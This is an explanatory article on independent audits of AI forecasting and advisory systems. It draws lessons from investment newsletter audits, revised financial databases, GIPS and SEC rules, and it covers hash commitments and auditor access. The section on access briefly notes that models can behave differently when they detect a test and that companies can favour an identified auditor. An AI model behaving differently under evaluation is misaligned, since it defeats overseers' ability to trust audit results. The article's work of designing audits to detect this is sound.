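# Independent long-term track record audits for AI forecasting and advisory systems

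## What a track record shows that a benchmark score does not

An AI forecasting system uses a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate how likely a future event is, such as a central bank cutting its interest rate in March or a named candidate winning an election. Several companies now sell such forecasts, and related programs give advice on investments and other decisions whose results take years to show. A track record audit assesses how far people should rely on these systems. An outside party collects the forecasts or recommendations as they come out, waits for the outcomes, and scores all of them under rules it fixed in advance. The system's track record is the complete, dated list of those forecasts or recommendations, with the outcome of each.

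The psychologist Philip Tetlock checked the track records of human experts long before anyone could do the same for machines. In the 1980s he noticed that respected analysts disagreed about the basic course of the cold war. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock collected economic and political predictions that events could prove right or wrong, then waited for the outcomes. The specialists did barely better than chance. Tetlock later described a small group of people who did forecast well, whom he called superforecasters. They are now the usual human standard for AI systems.

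### What the systems are and who makes them

A language model can answer a forecasting question unaided, but its training text ends at some date. Makers therefore place the model inside a scaffold, a program that directs its searches, repeats its forecasts and combines them. Metaculus, a website where people and programs publish forecasts, runs dozens of very simple scaffolds to compare models. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes how these bots typically search the internet, give the model a prompt of about thirty lines, collect five forecasts and submit a combination. The start-up Cassi AI has built a more elaborate scaffold. It splits a question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them and discards outdated or irrelevant results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*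 (July 2026). Several models then forecast, and another model reviews their reasoning and sets the final probability.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen among the start-ups that specialise in AI forecasting, and says general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them. Google DeepMind and xAI have entered their own systems in public tests. Hobbyists have also taken part, and they made seven of the ten best bots in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament.

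An advisory system recommends an action instead of stating a probability. It may pick shares, manage a portfolio or tell a firm which of two plans to follow. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains the demand for this: someone with a decision to make can do little with the probability of one outcome, and also needs to know why it is likely, what would change it and how the alternatives compare. (De Neufville works with Preseen, which sells forecasts.)

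Many products fall between forecasting and advice. In Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026), Mantic presents 100,000 forecasts of the 2027 revenue and earnings of every company in the S&P 500 share index, under fifty economic and political scenarios. Mantic's system made each forecast twice, once assuming the scenario happens and once assuming it does not. This is useful to an investor choosing between plans, but it makes the forecasts harder to score because only one in each pair can be checked against an outcome.

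### One question from start to finish

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives a good example of a forecast question: as of July 1, 2026, will the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter exceed the 0.6 percent first published for the first quarter? The wording names the source that will settle it, a release by the Office for National Statistics on August 13. It specifies the first estimate because statisticians later revise such figures. The threshold was already public, so the question's writer cannot set it to favor one answer. The quarter is over by July 1, but the question still tests forecasting because nobody outside the statistics office can look up the figure.

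Suppose a system answers 40 percent on July 1, then lowers its forecast to 30 percent in mid-July after some weak monthly figures appear. A proper record keeps both forecasts with their dates, since the later one drew on more information. On August 13 the statistics office publishes its estimate and the question is resolved, meaning it is officially settled as yes or no. The horizon, which is the time between a forecast and the resolution of its question, is 43 days for the first forecast and about four weeks for the second. A scoring rule, most often the Brier score, then turns the probability and the outcome into a number. A single score reveals very little, because a yes does not prove a 40 percent forecast wrong. It takes many questions to show whether events given 40 percent happen about that often.

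Some questions never resolve. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament. An honest record includes annulled questions, because a record keeper who can drop questions without disclosing it can hide bad forecasts.

If a system had filed its 40 percent on July 1, that would have been a live forecast, recorded before anyone could know the outcome. Wang and colleagues instead ran a backtest, in which the tester already knows the answer. They put the question to their systems after the figure was out and let them use only material published before July 1. Developers depend on backtests because they give results at once, but later information can leak in. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists leakage and the reliance on retrospective tests among the main limits on what anyone can conclude about these systems.

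The record also has to identify the version that produced the forecast, meaning the fixed combination of model, instructions, tools and data sources, because the model's name alone does not identify it. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) stress in *ForecastGym* that accuracy depends on the evidence a system retrieves as well as on the model that processes it. Wang and colleagues found that the model that forecast best without search gained little from search tools because it read less than one page per question. Two others that read far more moved into the leading group. A single setting can also affect accuracy. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher level of reasoning effort, and Wilson reports that the higher level did better in all eight pairs.

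### What a benchmark score leaves open

A benchmark gives many systems the same test and ranks them. The best-known forecasting benchmark is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ForecastBench draws new rounds of questions from prediction markets and from databases of economic and other statistics. In prediction markets, people bet on events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Every forecast on ForecastBench is live, which makes it much better evidence than a backtest.

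In tests on questions that resolve within weeks or a few months, the best AI systems score near the level of the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots in Metaculus's summer tournament, but chance could easily explain the small margin. According to Thinking Machines, two AI systems, one of them Mantic's, beat all of the more than 600 human entrants in that summer's Metaculus Cup. De Neufville thought a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people and now thinks they are close, but still calls such tournaments "exhibition results".

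A buyer can learn little from this about how well a system will forecast next year. A system can appear on the main ForecastBench leaderboard fifty days after its maker submits it, so a high rank may rest on less than two months of outcomes. The buyer also can't directly compare scores from different years. The questions differ, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a better score may mean a better system or an easier year. Some developments have also repeatedly surprised everyone. Alexander writes that earlier in 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI then solved one. A single miss like this could be chance, but Alexander describes forecasters underestimating AI progress in the same way every year.

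Accuracy on one subject is weak evidence of accuracy on another. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that accuracy varies sharply with the subject and with how the question is put. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the systems did well on average, but on about a quarter of the questions they did worse than someone who answers fifty-fifty to everything. Advice consists largely of answers to conditional questions, such as what happens to the economy if a particular party wins. Alexander reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had tried AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

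Models with higher benchmark scores can be worse at long-range forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) ranked about thirty language models by an index that combines many general benchmarks. They showed the models the opening weeks of American measles seasons from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine, and asked for a range of likely case numbers. The higher-ranked models forecast better two weeks ahead, had lost their advantage by eight weeks, and did worse from twelve weeks onward. They had projected the early growth too far upward, and in ordinary seasons the outbreak never came near their highest figures. The same reversal appeared with house prices before the American crash and with hyperinflation, but not with influenza or with artificial series that grew in a straight line, so it is not a general law about long horizons. Where it did appear, someone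 choosing a model by its benchmark rank would have chosen badly for the forecasts that take longest to check. The reversal disappeared when Merrill and colleagues scored only whether the number would pass a single threshold, as most forecasting benchmarks do.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) reports a similar finding for advisory systems. It put language models in charge of portfolios on live markets, and the models that led a popular general leaderboard did not lead in trading. Buyers may read that leaderboard as a predictor of investment returns, although it was never meant to be one.

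A track record can also show how a system performs after its maker replaces the model. A benchmark score applies only to the version that was tested, and a customer who signs a three-year contract will probably use several. Metaculus let outside bot makers change their bots during the spring season, so one name on the final leaderboard may cover several versions. A newer model is often better, but a buyer can't assume so. Among the bots that Metaculus itself ran with identical prompts, the one using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 finished above the one using its successor, GPT-5.2, although the gap was small enough to be chance.

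Like a benchmark score, a track record covers only past performance and cannot guarantee the next forecast. But because each entry carries its date, subject, horizon and model version, a reader can pick out the forecasts that resemble the ones they need and check whether accuracy held up the last time the maker changed the model. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor the health of American democracy, has published a small example. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts, and keeps resolved and annulled questions on display so that the record stays complete. Mantic's system made its forecasts on June 16, while some of FutureSearch's came as late as July 27, so anyone who compared the two without looking at the dates would give FutureSearch credit for up to six weeks of extra news.

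### Four faults that investors learned to look for

Buyers of investment advice have long seen impressive track records turn out to mean little. One reason is survivorship bias. Funds tend to close after doing badly, so a list of the funds on sale today omits those failures and makes the whole trade look better than it was. The same bias could easily arise in AI forecasting. ForecastBench has entries from anonymous teams, which visitors see only after switching them on, and a developer with several such entries could announce the best and not mention the others.

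Changed strategies are harder to spot. A fund may keep advertising ten years of returns after the manager who earned them has left. Such a change behind the same name and published record takes a fund months or years, but a software company can make one overnight by switching models.

Self-reported results come from the party with the most to gain. Mantic supports its 100,000 forecasts for 2027 with a test it ran itself on 200 questions. All the test forecasts were made after September 15, 2026, and Mantic published on November 24, so none can have had a horizon longer than ten weeks. Companies will not report their full 2027 revenue until that year is over. I see no sign of a problem with the test, but it covers a different task from forecasting 2027 results, and no outsider chose the questions.

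The last fault is mistaking luck for skill. By August 11, 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, according to Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst. Even if none of them had any skill, a statistical test with a 5% false positive rate would identify about 26 as skilled. Dominus corrected for this on the questions taken from prediction markets and found that no forecaster, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price.

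To guard against these faults, the auditor starts before the first forecast arrives by writing down which questions count, what qualifies as a new version, how the scoring will work, and which baseline (a forecaster, a price or a simple rule) the system has to beat. The auditor then records every forecast when it is issued, logs each version change, and keeps systems on the list after they shut down. As questions resolve, the auditor takes the outcomes from the named sources, scores the forecasts, compares them with the baseline on the same questions, and calculates how much of the difference luck could explain. Forecasts that look many years ahead stay open in the record until they resolve, and recommendations have a separate scoring method. Finally, the auditor publishes the results and the full list behind them.

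## How newsletters and funds are audited, and what self-reported records hide

Since 1980, Mark Hulbert has audited investment newsletters, which tell subscribers which shares or funds to buy and sell. Auditors of AI systems can copy much of his method. Before he started, according to Kiplinger's *Investment Newsletters Lose Their Referee*, readers could not tell which newsletters were worth the money, and some publishers advertised misleading or false results. His own newsletter, the Hulbert Financial Digest, published the return a subscriber would have earned by following each of the others.

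### Turning advice into a return

Hulbert and his four analysts subscribed anonymously and recorded the editors' hotline updates. An editor who recognized the auditor on the subscriber list might have sent him the advice early. An AI company could similarly recognize an auditor's account and answer it with a stronger model.

Each recommendation then needs a date and a price. Hulbert Ratings' *How We Calculate Newsletters' Track Records* bases both on when an anonymous subscriber could first have acted on the advice. If the advice arrives before the New York Stock Exchange opens, Hulbert uses the average of that day's high and low prices. If it arrives during trading, Hulbert uses the closing price, and if it arrives in the evening, the average of the next day's high and low. An editor who wants a different price, such as the opening price, has to say so in the advice.

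The rule can greatly change the reported gain. Suppose a share closes at $50, a newsletter recommends it that evening, and the share trades between $53 and $57 the next day as subscribers rush to buy. Hulbert records a purchase at $55. If the share later reaches $60, he credits the newsletter with a 9 percent gain, while an editor who counted from the earlier close would advertise 20 percent.

Hulbert also deducts the trading costs a subscriber would pay. He raises each purchase price and lowers each sale price to allow for the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. He subtracts a commission, currently 0.05 percent for shares and 1.5 percent for options, along with any entry or exit fees on funds. He counts dividends toward the return but ignores taxes.

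Many newsletters name shares without saying how much of each to buy or when to sell. *Methodology for Dealing with Ambiguous Advice* sets out the common rules Hulbert uses to build portfolios for these newsletters. Each portfolio is fully invested, uses no borrowed money, holds only the shares the newsletter currently rates most highly, and puts the same amount into each. An editor can override any of these rules with a specific instruction. If a newsletter adds an eleventh share to a list of ten without naming one to sell, Hulbert sells part of each of the ten so that all eleven have equal weight, and he charges no commission on these trades.

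Editors objected most to Hulbert's treatment of "hold" ratings. When a newsletter downgrades a share from "buy" to "hold", Hulbert sells it. Howard Ruff, who edited The Ruff Times, complained that if he recommended a share at $64 and moved it to "hold" at $70, and it then rose to $90, Hulbert would credit him only with the rise to $70. Hulbert replied that he puts the proceeds into the shares Ruff then rates more highly, so the rule hurts Ruff only if his "holds" go on to beat his "buys". He also argued that if a newsletter recommended IBM in January 1980 and has rated it "hold" ever since, only people who subscribed that January would have bought it on the newsletter's advice.

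Other rules would also be reasonable, and Hulbert concedes that subscribers who faithfully follow the same vague advice can end up with different returns. It matters more that he chose his rule before seeing the results and applies it to everyone. Before the crash of October 1987, one newsletter told readers to keep 5 percent of their money in put options, which pay off when prices fall. By mid-November the options had grown to nearly half the portfolio, and the next issue told readers to "continue" holding 5 percent. An auditor who decided only then whether the advice meant selling the excess or keeping it could choose to make the newsletter look brilliant or ordinary.

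An audit with fixed rules can still miss some advice. In late 2000 the newsletter editor Bob Brinker recommended a trade in the Nasdaq 100 share index that lost money. Hulbert left the trade out of Brinker's record because Brinker had not made it in his newsletter's model portfolios, and angry readers wrote in about the omission, according to Kiplinger's *Four Top Performing Newsletters*. An AI adviser may give advice through a chat window, a weekly email and a managed portfolio, so its auditor should state at the start which of these count.

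### What the audited table contains, and who pays for it

Two newsletters that Hulbert has followed since June 30, 1980 show why he publishes more than one number. The figures below come from Hulbert Ratings' *Performance through 1-31-2026 from when Hulbert began tracking newsletter* (2026). The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what safe government bills pay), divided by the variability of that return.

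| June 30, 1980 to January 31, 2026 | Gain per year | Variability of monthly returns | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Prudent Speculator, average of its portfolios | 14.54% | 8.43 | 0.49 |
| NoLoad FundX, average of its portfolios | 12.21% | 4.49 | 0.57 |
| NoLoad FundX, core stock funds only | 13.80% | 4.35 | 0.68 |
| American stock market (Wilshire 5000 index) | 11.95% | 4.43 | 0.56 |

The Prudent Speculator beat the market by more than two and a half percentage points a year, but its returns swung almost twice as widely, and its Sharpe ratio is below the market's. NoLoad FundX has a portfolio that did much better than the market on both measures. Its publisher could fairly advertise that portfolio alone, but readers would then miss that the newsletter's average was only slightly ahead of the market, which they can see in Hulbert because it prints both. Neither record guarantees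 future results. *The performance of investment newsletters*, a study of newsletters in Hulbert's data, found that past success no longer predicted later success once it measured abnormal returns, which are returns minus what the risks taken would have earned.

The audit nearly ended when Dow Jones closed Hulbert's digest at the end of January 2016 because, Hulbert told Kiplinger, it did not see a profitable business in it. Dow Jones had acquired the digest in 2005 when it bought CBS MarketWatch, the website that had owned it since 2002. Hulbert then formed his own company, Hulbert Ratings, which took over the old records and continued them by the same method. Its scoreboards now run through October 31, 2026.

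The new company gets its income from the newsletters instead. They all pay the same flat fee to be in the table, so a publisher cannot buy a better rating by paying more. But publishers now decide whether Hulbert audits them, and one with a poor record has little reason to pay. In his last issue under Dow Jones, Hulbert reported that fewer than 10 percent of the advisers with complete data had beaten the stock market between mid-1980 and January 2016. In the January 2026 table, seven of the thirteen newsletters have a higher average return than the market over the time he has tracked them. The periods differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a reader who saw only the second would think far better of newsletters. Readers would likewise think better of AI systems if AI companies could choose whether to pay for an audit and only the confident ones did.

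### The Beardstown Ladies

Self-reported records can be badly wrong without anyone intending to deceive. The Beardstown Ladies, an Illinois investment club, reported an average return of 23.4 percent a year from 1984 to 1993 in their first book, which sold more than 800,000 copies. The accounting firm Price Waterhouse later audited the club's books and found that the true figure was 9.1 percent, according to CNNfn's *Beardstown blunder* (1998). The stock market returned about 15 percent a year over the same period, according to Deseret News' *Beardstown Ladies sorry for slip up*. Over ten years, $10,000 would have grown to about $82,000 at the advertised rate, about $24,000 at the audited rate, and roughly $40,000 in the market.

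Shane Tritsch, a journalist at Chicago magazine, wrote the article that led to the audit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Grandmother Clause*, the book's copyright page carried a disclaimer that the return included the members' regular dues, but nobody noticed it for years. Counting dues as profit inflates a return. A club that starts the year with $100,000, collects $4,800 in dues and earns nothing on its shares would report a gain of almost 5 percent. The accountants, however, traced the error to an apparent data-entry mistake by the club's treasurer. The 23.4 percent covered only about two years, 1991 and 1992.

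Tritsch was right to doubt the number but could not have found the cause from the book, because finding it required the club's accounts. Price Waterhouse also calculated a return of 15.3 percent a year from the club's start through 1997, so the audited result can be poor or respectable depending only on the period chosen. For the same reason, an auditor of an AI system should choose the period in advance.

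### Histories that change after the event

The Beardstown figure was wrong from the day the club published it, but a record can also be right at first and change later. A reader who sees only the current copy cannot detect the change. Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009), in *Rewriting History*, found such changes in I/B/E/S, a database of brokerage analysts' "buy", "hold" and "sell" recommendations. They compared seven copies of the whole database, downloaded between 2000 and 2007. For each pair of successive copies, they matched entries by broker, company and date, and counted the differences in the years both copies covered.

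Entries for past recommendations should have been identical in every copy, but between 1.6 and 21.7 percent of them differed from one copy to the next. Across all the copies, Ljungqvist and colleagues counted 131,413 deletions, 74,214 additions, 15,828 changed recommendations and 23,838 cases in which the analyst's name had disappeared. Bold recommendations, those far from other analysts' views, changed more often than ordinary ones.

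Thomson Financial, which owned the database, attributed this to record-keeping errors and rating conversions, although it looks like analysts hiding their failures. Brokers word their ratings differently, so I/B/E/S used a table to translate each broker's wording into a five-point scale. When a broker adopted a new wording, clerks sometimes overwrote the old one, and every past recommendation that used it dropped out of the database. All 1,716 of one broker's "market perform" recommendations disappeared this way in September 2001 and returned in November 2002. Most of the changed recommendations, however, came from brokers that had simplified their rating scales and asked Thomson to convert their old ratings too.

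Even innocent changes to the records distorted the results. Ljungqvist and colleagues tested persistence, the degree to which past performance predicts later performance. They grouped analysts by how well their past upgrades and downgrades had done, then measured how much the best group outperformed the worst over the next six months. The gap was about a fifth wider in the 2002 copy than in the corrected data, so someone using that copy to choose analysts would have relied too much on their past records. An AI company that switched from verbal ratings to percentages could introduce the same error by converting its old forecasts to match.

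Hedge funds, lightly regulated private investment funds, have stronger reasons to change their histories. They report their own monthly returns to commercial databases, where investors look for funds to buy. Until 2014, American rules barred them from advertising, which made these databases one of their few ways to attract money. Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield (2015), in *Change You Can Believe In?*, compared copies of several databases from 2007 to 2011 to see whether funds' past returns had changed.

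According to Patton's (2016) summary of the study, 45 percent of the 12,128 funds had changed at least one past monthly return by 0.01 percentage points or more. About 21 percent had changed one by at least a percentage point, in a period when the average monthly return was 0.62 percent. Obvious typing errors explained less than 2 percent of the changes. Almost half of the changes were to returns more than a year old, so they weren't the quick corrections a manager may make after publishing an estimate for assets that are hard to price.

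On average, the revisions lowered past returns, even though this made the funds' records less attractive. This may be partly because of how funds pay their managers. Many funds have a high-water mark, meaning that the manager earns a performance fee only when the fund rises above its previous peak, and a lower past peak is easier to beat. When funds with a high-water mark revised past returns, they lowered them by an average of 0.62 percentage points, while funds without one raised them by an average of 0.40 points.

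A fund that later revises a return downward can also mislead investors, because they may have bought because of the first figure. A 2012 draft by Patton and colleagues describes a real, unnamed fund that reported a double-digit gain in the last quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis, which put it among the top tenth of funds. A few months later the fund replaced the gain with a large loss, and in 2009 it closed.

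Funds that had never revised their returns later beat funds that had by about 0.3 percentage points a month, or 3.6 percent a year, and adjusting for risk barely changed the gap. Patton and colleagues could detect this only because they had kept the old copies. Institutional Investor's *Much Ado About Hedge Fund Revisions* called most of the revisions "tinkering", arguing that investors know interim figures are unaudited estimates and expect small corrections. That is fair for changes of a hundredth of a percentage point, and the 45 percent figure includes many of those, but it does not explain the gap in later returns.

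Some evidence suggests that outside auditing makes reported returns more accurate. Liang (2002) compared 1999 and 2001 copies of one hedge fund database and found 3,638 monthly returns that no longer matched. The mismatches averaged 0.46 percentage points for funds with a recorded audit date and 0.69 for funds without one. Larger funds are more likely to hire auditors and may keep better books, but the audit date remained the strongest predictor of accurate figures in a separate comparison of two databases that adjusted for size and other characteristics.

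### The industry's own standard

The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are voluntary rules for how investment firms report their results, run by CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. More than 1,600 organizations claim to comply, including the 25 largest asset managers, according to *Global Investment Performance Standards* (Shashoua, 2026). A firm must comply as a whole. It may not claim compliance for just one well-run fund, or say it complies "except for" some rule.

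The central device is the composite, which groups all the portfolios a firm manages with the same strategy. Suppose a firm runs three accounts for growth investors: one holds $60 million and gains 2 percent, another holds $30 million and gains 5 percent, and the last holds $10 million and gains 20 percent. CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019) requires the firm to report the average weighted by size, 4.7 percent, so it cannot present the 20 percent alone. Every real account that pays fees and leaves the decisions to the firm must belong to at least one composite. When a client leaves, the account's past results stay in the composite, and if the firm redefines a composite, it cannot apply the new definition to earlier years. An AI company that sets up the same adviser for a hundred clients could report its results in the same way.

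A new firm must show at least five years of results, or its whole history if that is shorter, and then add another year of results each year until it has ten. It may not join actual and theoretical results in a single record. It also may not convert a return from less than a year into an annual rate, because one lucky month could then look like a very good year.

Managers often change employers and want to take their records with them. CFA Institute allows a new firm to continue an old record only if nearly all the people who made the investment decisions have joined it, their decision process remains intact and independent, the firm has documents supporting the figures, and there is no gap in the record. If there is a gap but the other conditions hold, the firm may show the earlier results separately. In an AI system the model makes the decisions, so the rule, read literally, would end the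 record whenever the company replaced the model, which may be too strict for a minor update.

A firm that finds a material error in a report must correct it and send the new version to its current verifier, and to any current client or former verifier who received the old one. It must also make every reasonable effort to get the correction to prospective clients who received the report. It does not have to tell former clients, although some of them may have hired the firm because of the wrong number. Still, people who relied on a figure usually learn that it has changed, whereas investors who looked up a hedge fund in a database usually did not.

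Verification is optional. An outside company checks whether a firm's policies for building composites and for calculating, presenting and distributing results meet the standards, and whether the whole firm follows them. This does not guarantee that any particular report is accurate. A firm can also pay for a separate performance examination of a single composite, which comes closer to checking a track record. A firm that has lost money every year can pass both, because neither assesses the manager's skill.

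CFA Institute last revised the standards fully in 2020 and has since added rules for particular groups. These include guidance for firms that both advise on and manage the investments of institutions such as pension funds, which took effect on December 31, 2025 (CFA Institute, 2026). A further draft is open for public comment until December 15, 2026. The bigger weakness is that some managers do not take part. Sean Gilligan, who sits on the institute's technical committee, told Shashoua that managers of alternative assets, a category that includes hedge funds, avoid compliance unless clients require it. Clients rarely do, he said, because they do not want to limit their choice of managers. AI companies will probably behave the same way until large customers ask for audited records.

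### Where the law steps in

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also regulates what investment advisers may claim in advertisements, through a marketing rule they have had to follow since November 2022. The rule defines hypothetical performance as results that no actual portfolio of the adviser achieved, including backtests, model portfolios and projections. An adviser may advertise such results only if it has policies to ensure that they suit the finances and goals of the intended audience, and it must explain the assumptions and risks behind them. When it adopted the rule, the SEC said that advisers would generally be unable to meet these conditions in advertising to the general public.

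Predecessor performance is a record that someone earned at another firm. An adviser may advertise it if the people mainly responsible for the results now manage accounts at the new firm, the old and new accounts are similar enough, and the advertisement prominently discloses where the record comes from. The adviser may leave out some of the old accounts only if this does not make the results materially better. A similar condition applies to the accounts an adviser runs now. NSCP Currents (2021), a magazine for compliance staff, pointed out that an adviser would probably have to calculate the results of every account anyway to know whether it could leave any out. SEC staff added guidance in March 2025, and Shashoua reports that under it the agency will not take action over certain ways of presenting portfolio performance as long as they do not mislead.

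In the SEC's first case under the rule, in August 2023, the adviser Titan Global Capital Management agreed to pay more than $1 million after advertising an annualized return of 2,700 percent on a cryptocurrency strategy. The figure was hypothetical and assumed that the strategy's first three weeks would repeat for a whole year.

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases against advisers over false claims about AI. Delphia had told clients that it used machine learning on their personal data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial advisor and promised expert AI-driven forecasts, and the SEC found these claims false too. The two firms paid $400,000 in total. Both cases concerned whether the firms had the technology they described. A firm that does use AI but forecasts poorly would not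 have broken the law in this way. The marketing rule also applies only to investment advisers, so a company that sells forecasts of elections or wars can advertise its backtests without meeting the rule's conditions.

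## Keeping an AI system's record: capture, access and the auditor's independence

An auditor of AI forecasts usually has to build the record without legal power over the company. Copying old forecasts from the company's website is not enough, because the company may already have edited or deleted some. The auditor could also make mistakes or be biased. A sound procedure lets later readers check that neither the company nor the auditor changed a forecast after the system made it.

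### Collecting and logging the forecasts

The auditor releases the questions to every system at the same time, with a deadline and under rules it has already fixed. In spring 2026 Metaculus released a question every two hours, day and night, and closed each one after ninety minutes. Metaculus forbids human involvement in the bots' forecasts, and anyone who wanted to break that rule regularly would have had to stay up all night. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, entrants download 500 questions at midnight UTC and have until the end of that day to upload their forecasts. This longer window gives slow systems time to finish, but it also gives a person more time to adjust a system's answers, and news may break before the last entrants submit.

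If the auditor wants to compare AI systems with people, both need the same deadline for each question. Metaculus gave its professional forecasters three days for each question and opened it to the bots for the last ninety minutes, so neither group could use later news than the other. It also hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

For the 40 percent forecast of British growth described earlier, the auditor should then log the probability, the exact question, the time the forecast arrived, the version number, the model and its settings, the instructions, the tools, the pages the system retrieved and the raw output of every run. Suppose the system forecast five times, got 30, 38, 40, 45 and 70 percent, and submitted the median. If the maker later switches to the average, about 45 percent here, the log will show why the forecasts moved.

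The retrieved pages can also show where a forecast came from. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its prompt, so the model did little more than repeat them. Someone who had only the probabilities, and didn't know the model had seen the prices, could not have discovered this.

The log should also include failures. Metaculus's software rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the range the question allows, and Metaculus acknowledges that bots therefore aren't penalized for their worst forecasts. Its own bots answered an average of 307 of the 327 spring questions and missed the rest for reasons such as outages at a model's provider and badly formatted replies. In either case, a customer would have received a useless answer or none at all, so an auditor should keep the rejected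 forecasts and report the unanswered questions.

Makers will not disclose everything. Metaculus said in its 2024 rules that it did not want to discourage entrants with trade secrets by forcing them to reveal their prompts and designs. It accepts either the code or a description of how the bot works, but entrants must let a staff member inspect the code. The winner of the spring tournament, GreeneiBot2, supplied only a public description, which Metaculus passed on without vouching for it. An auditor can accept similar secrecy if the maker deposits the full instructions under seal, so that someone can check them in a dispute.

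### Sealing a forecast with a hash

A company may not want to reveal a forecast right away, because its subscribers have paid to see it first. It can still prove later that it made the forecast on time if it publishes a cryptographic commitment when it makes the forecast. To create one, the company writes a short text containing the question, the date and the forecast, such as "40 percent", adds a long random number, and runs the whole text through a hash function. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any text into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string.

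The company sends the string, called a hash, to the auditor, who publishes it with the time it arrived. After the question resolves, the company reveals the text and the random number. Anyone can then run them through SHA-256, and if the result matches the published hash, the company had settled on that text by the recorded time. To pretend that it had forecast 10 percent, the company would need a random number that, combined with the new text, produced the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find one.

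Without the random number, a rival could work out the forecast by hashing the text with each of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 and seeing which result matched. A random number of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to try.

The hash does not show when it was made, so the company should not post it only on its own website, where it could backdate the page. A matching hash also does not show that the AI system made the forecast, because an employee could have typed "40 percent" by hand.

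A company can also commit to many forecasts and reveal only the good ones. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. A company with no forecasting ability can hash each set separately and publish all the hashes before the deadline. After the questions resolve, it can reveal only the set that turned out to be entirely correct, and that set's hash and publication date will pass verification.

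To prevent this, the auditor accepts one commitment per system for each question, publishes the full list at the deadline, and requires the company to open every one. It can score an unopened commitment as if the system had put 100 percent on the wrong answer, which gives the worst possible Brier score, 1. The company could still enter the same system under many names, so the auditor also needs a register of all entries.

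Commitments are harder to rely on when questions take years to resolve. The company may lose the random number or go out of business, and then nobody could open the commitment. It should leave a copy of the text and the number with a third party, such as a law firm. Researchers have also broken older hash functions, including SHA-1, so an auditor who keeps a record for decades should rehash the whole archive with a newer function while the old one is still secure.

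The auditor can use the same method to prove that it has not altered its own log. Each evening it publishes a hash computed from that day's entries and the previous day's hash. If it later changed an entry from March, the hashes from that day onward would no longer match the published ones, and anyone who had saved a later hash could detect the change. ForecastBench has a simpler safeguard for forecasts that need not stay secret. It publishes each set for download one day after submission, so outsiders can keep their own copies.

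### What each kind of access can verify

An auditor can obtain forecasts through an ordinary customer account, through an account the company knows is the auditor's, or by working inside the company.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What the auditor must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared customer account | The forecasts a paying customer receives, and when | Which version produced them |
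| Declared auditor account | Version numbers, settings, raw output and older versions, if the company supplies them | That customers get the same system |
| Access inside the company | Instructions, release records, and whether customers use the system under audit | That the company has not hidden other systems or records |

Hulbert subscribed anonymously because a company cannot favor an auditor it cannot identify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, similarly warns that special treatment would undermine tests of a company's defenses against misuse. It also notes that researchers may have to break a company's terms of use to do this work, and calls for legal protection for those who do so in good faith. Without that protection, the auditor should check that the terms allow scoring and publishing the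 forecasts.

A single customer account may not receive typical answers. As Brundage and colleagues explain, a company can adapt its system to each user, or send some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day. The auditor should therefore use several accounts at different times of day. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so the auditor's questions should look like those of other customers.

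A declared account gives the auditor details that customers never see, but it also lets the company identify the auditor's questions and give them extra care. The auditor can check for this by sending the same 200 questions through the declared account and two undeclared ones within the same hour. Language models rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so forecasts from the two undeclared accounts might differ by an average of four percentage points. If the declared account differs from each of them by about the same amount, there is no sign of special treatment. A difference of twelve points would need explaining, and the auditor can ask the company about it long before any of the questions resolve.

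An auditor working inside the company can find out whether the system under audit is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues suggest developing a statistical signature of a model's output and using it to compare the audited model with the deployed one. They expect auditors with months of access to documents, staff and parts of the system to catch sloppy practice and hand-picked test results, but not a determined effort to hide a system from them.

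Such access is expensive. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a safety audit lasting from several weeks to a few months and relying mainly on a declared account would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that a deeper audit would cost $1 million or more. Checking forecasts is a narrower job and should cost less, but a start-up could hardly afford a permanent team of auditors. A sensible compromise is for the auditor to score the forecasts from undeclared accounts, use a declared account to learn about versions, and work inside the company occasionally or after a dispute.

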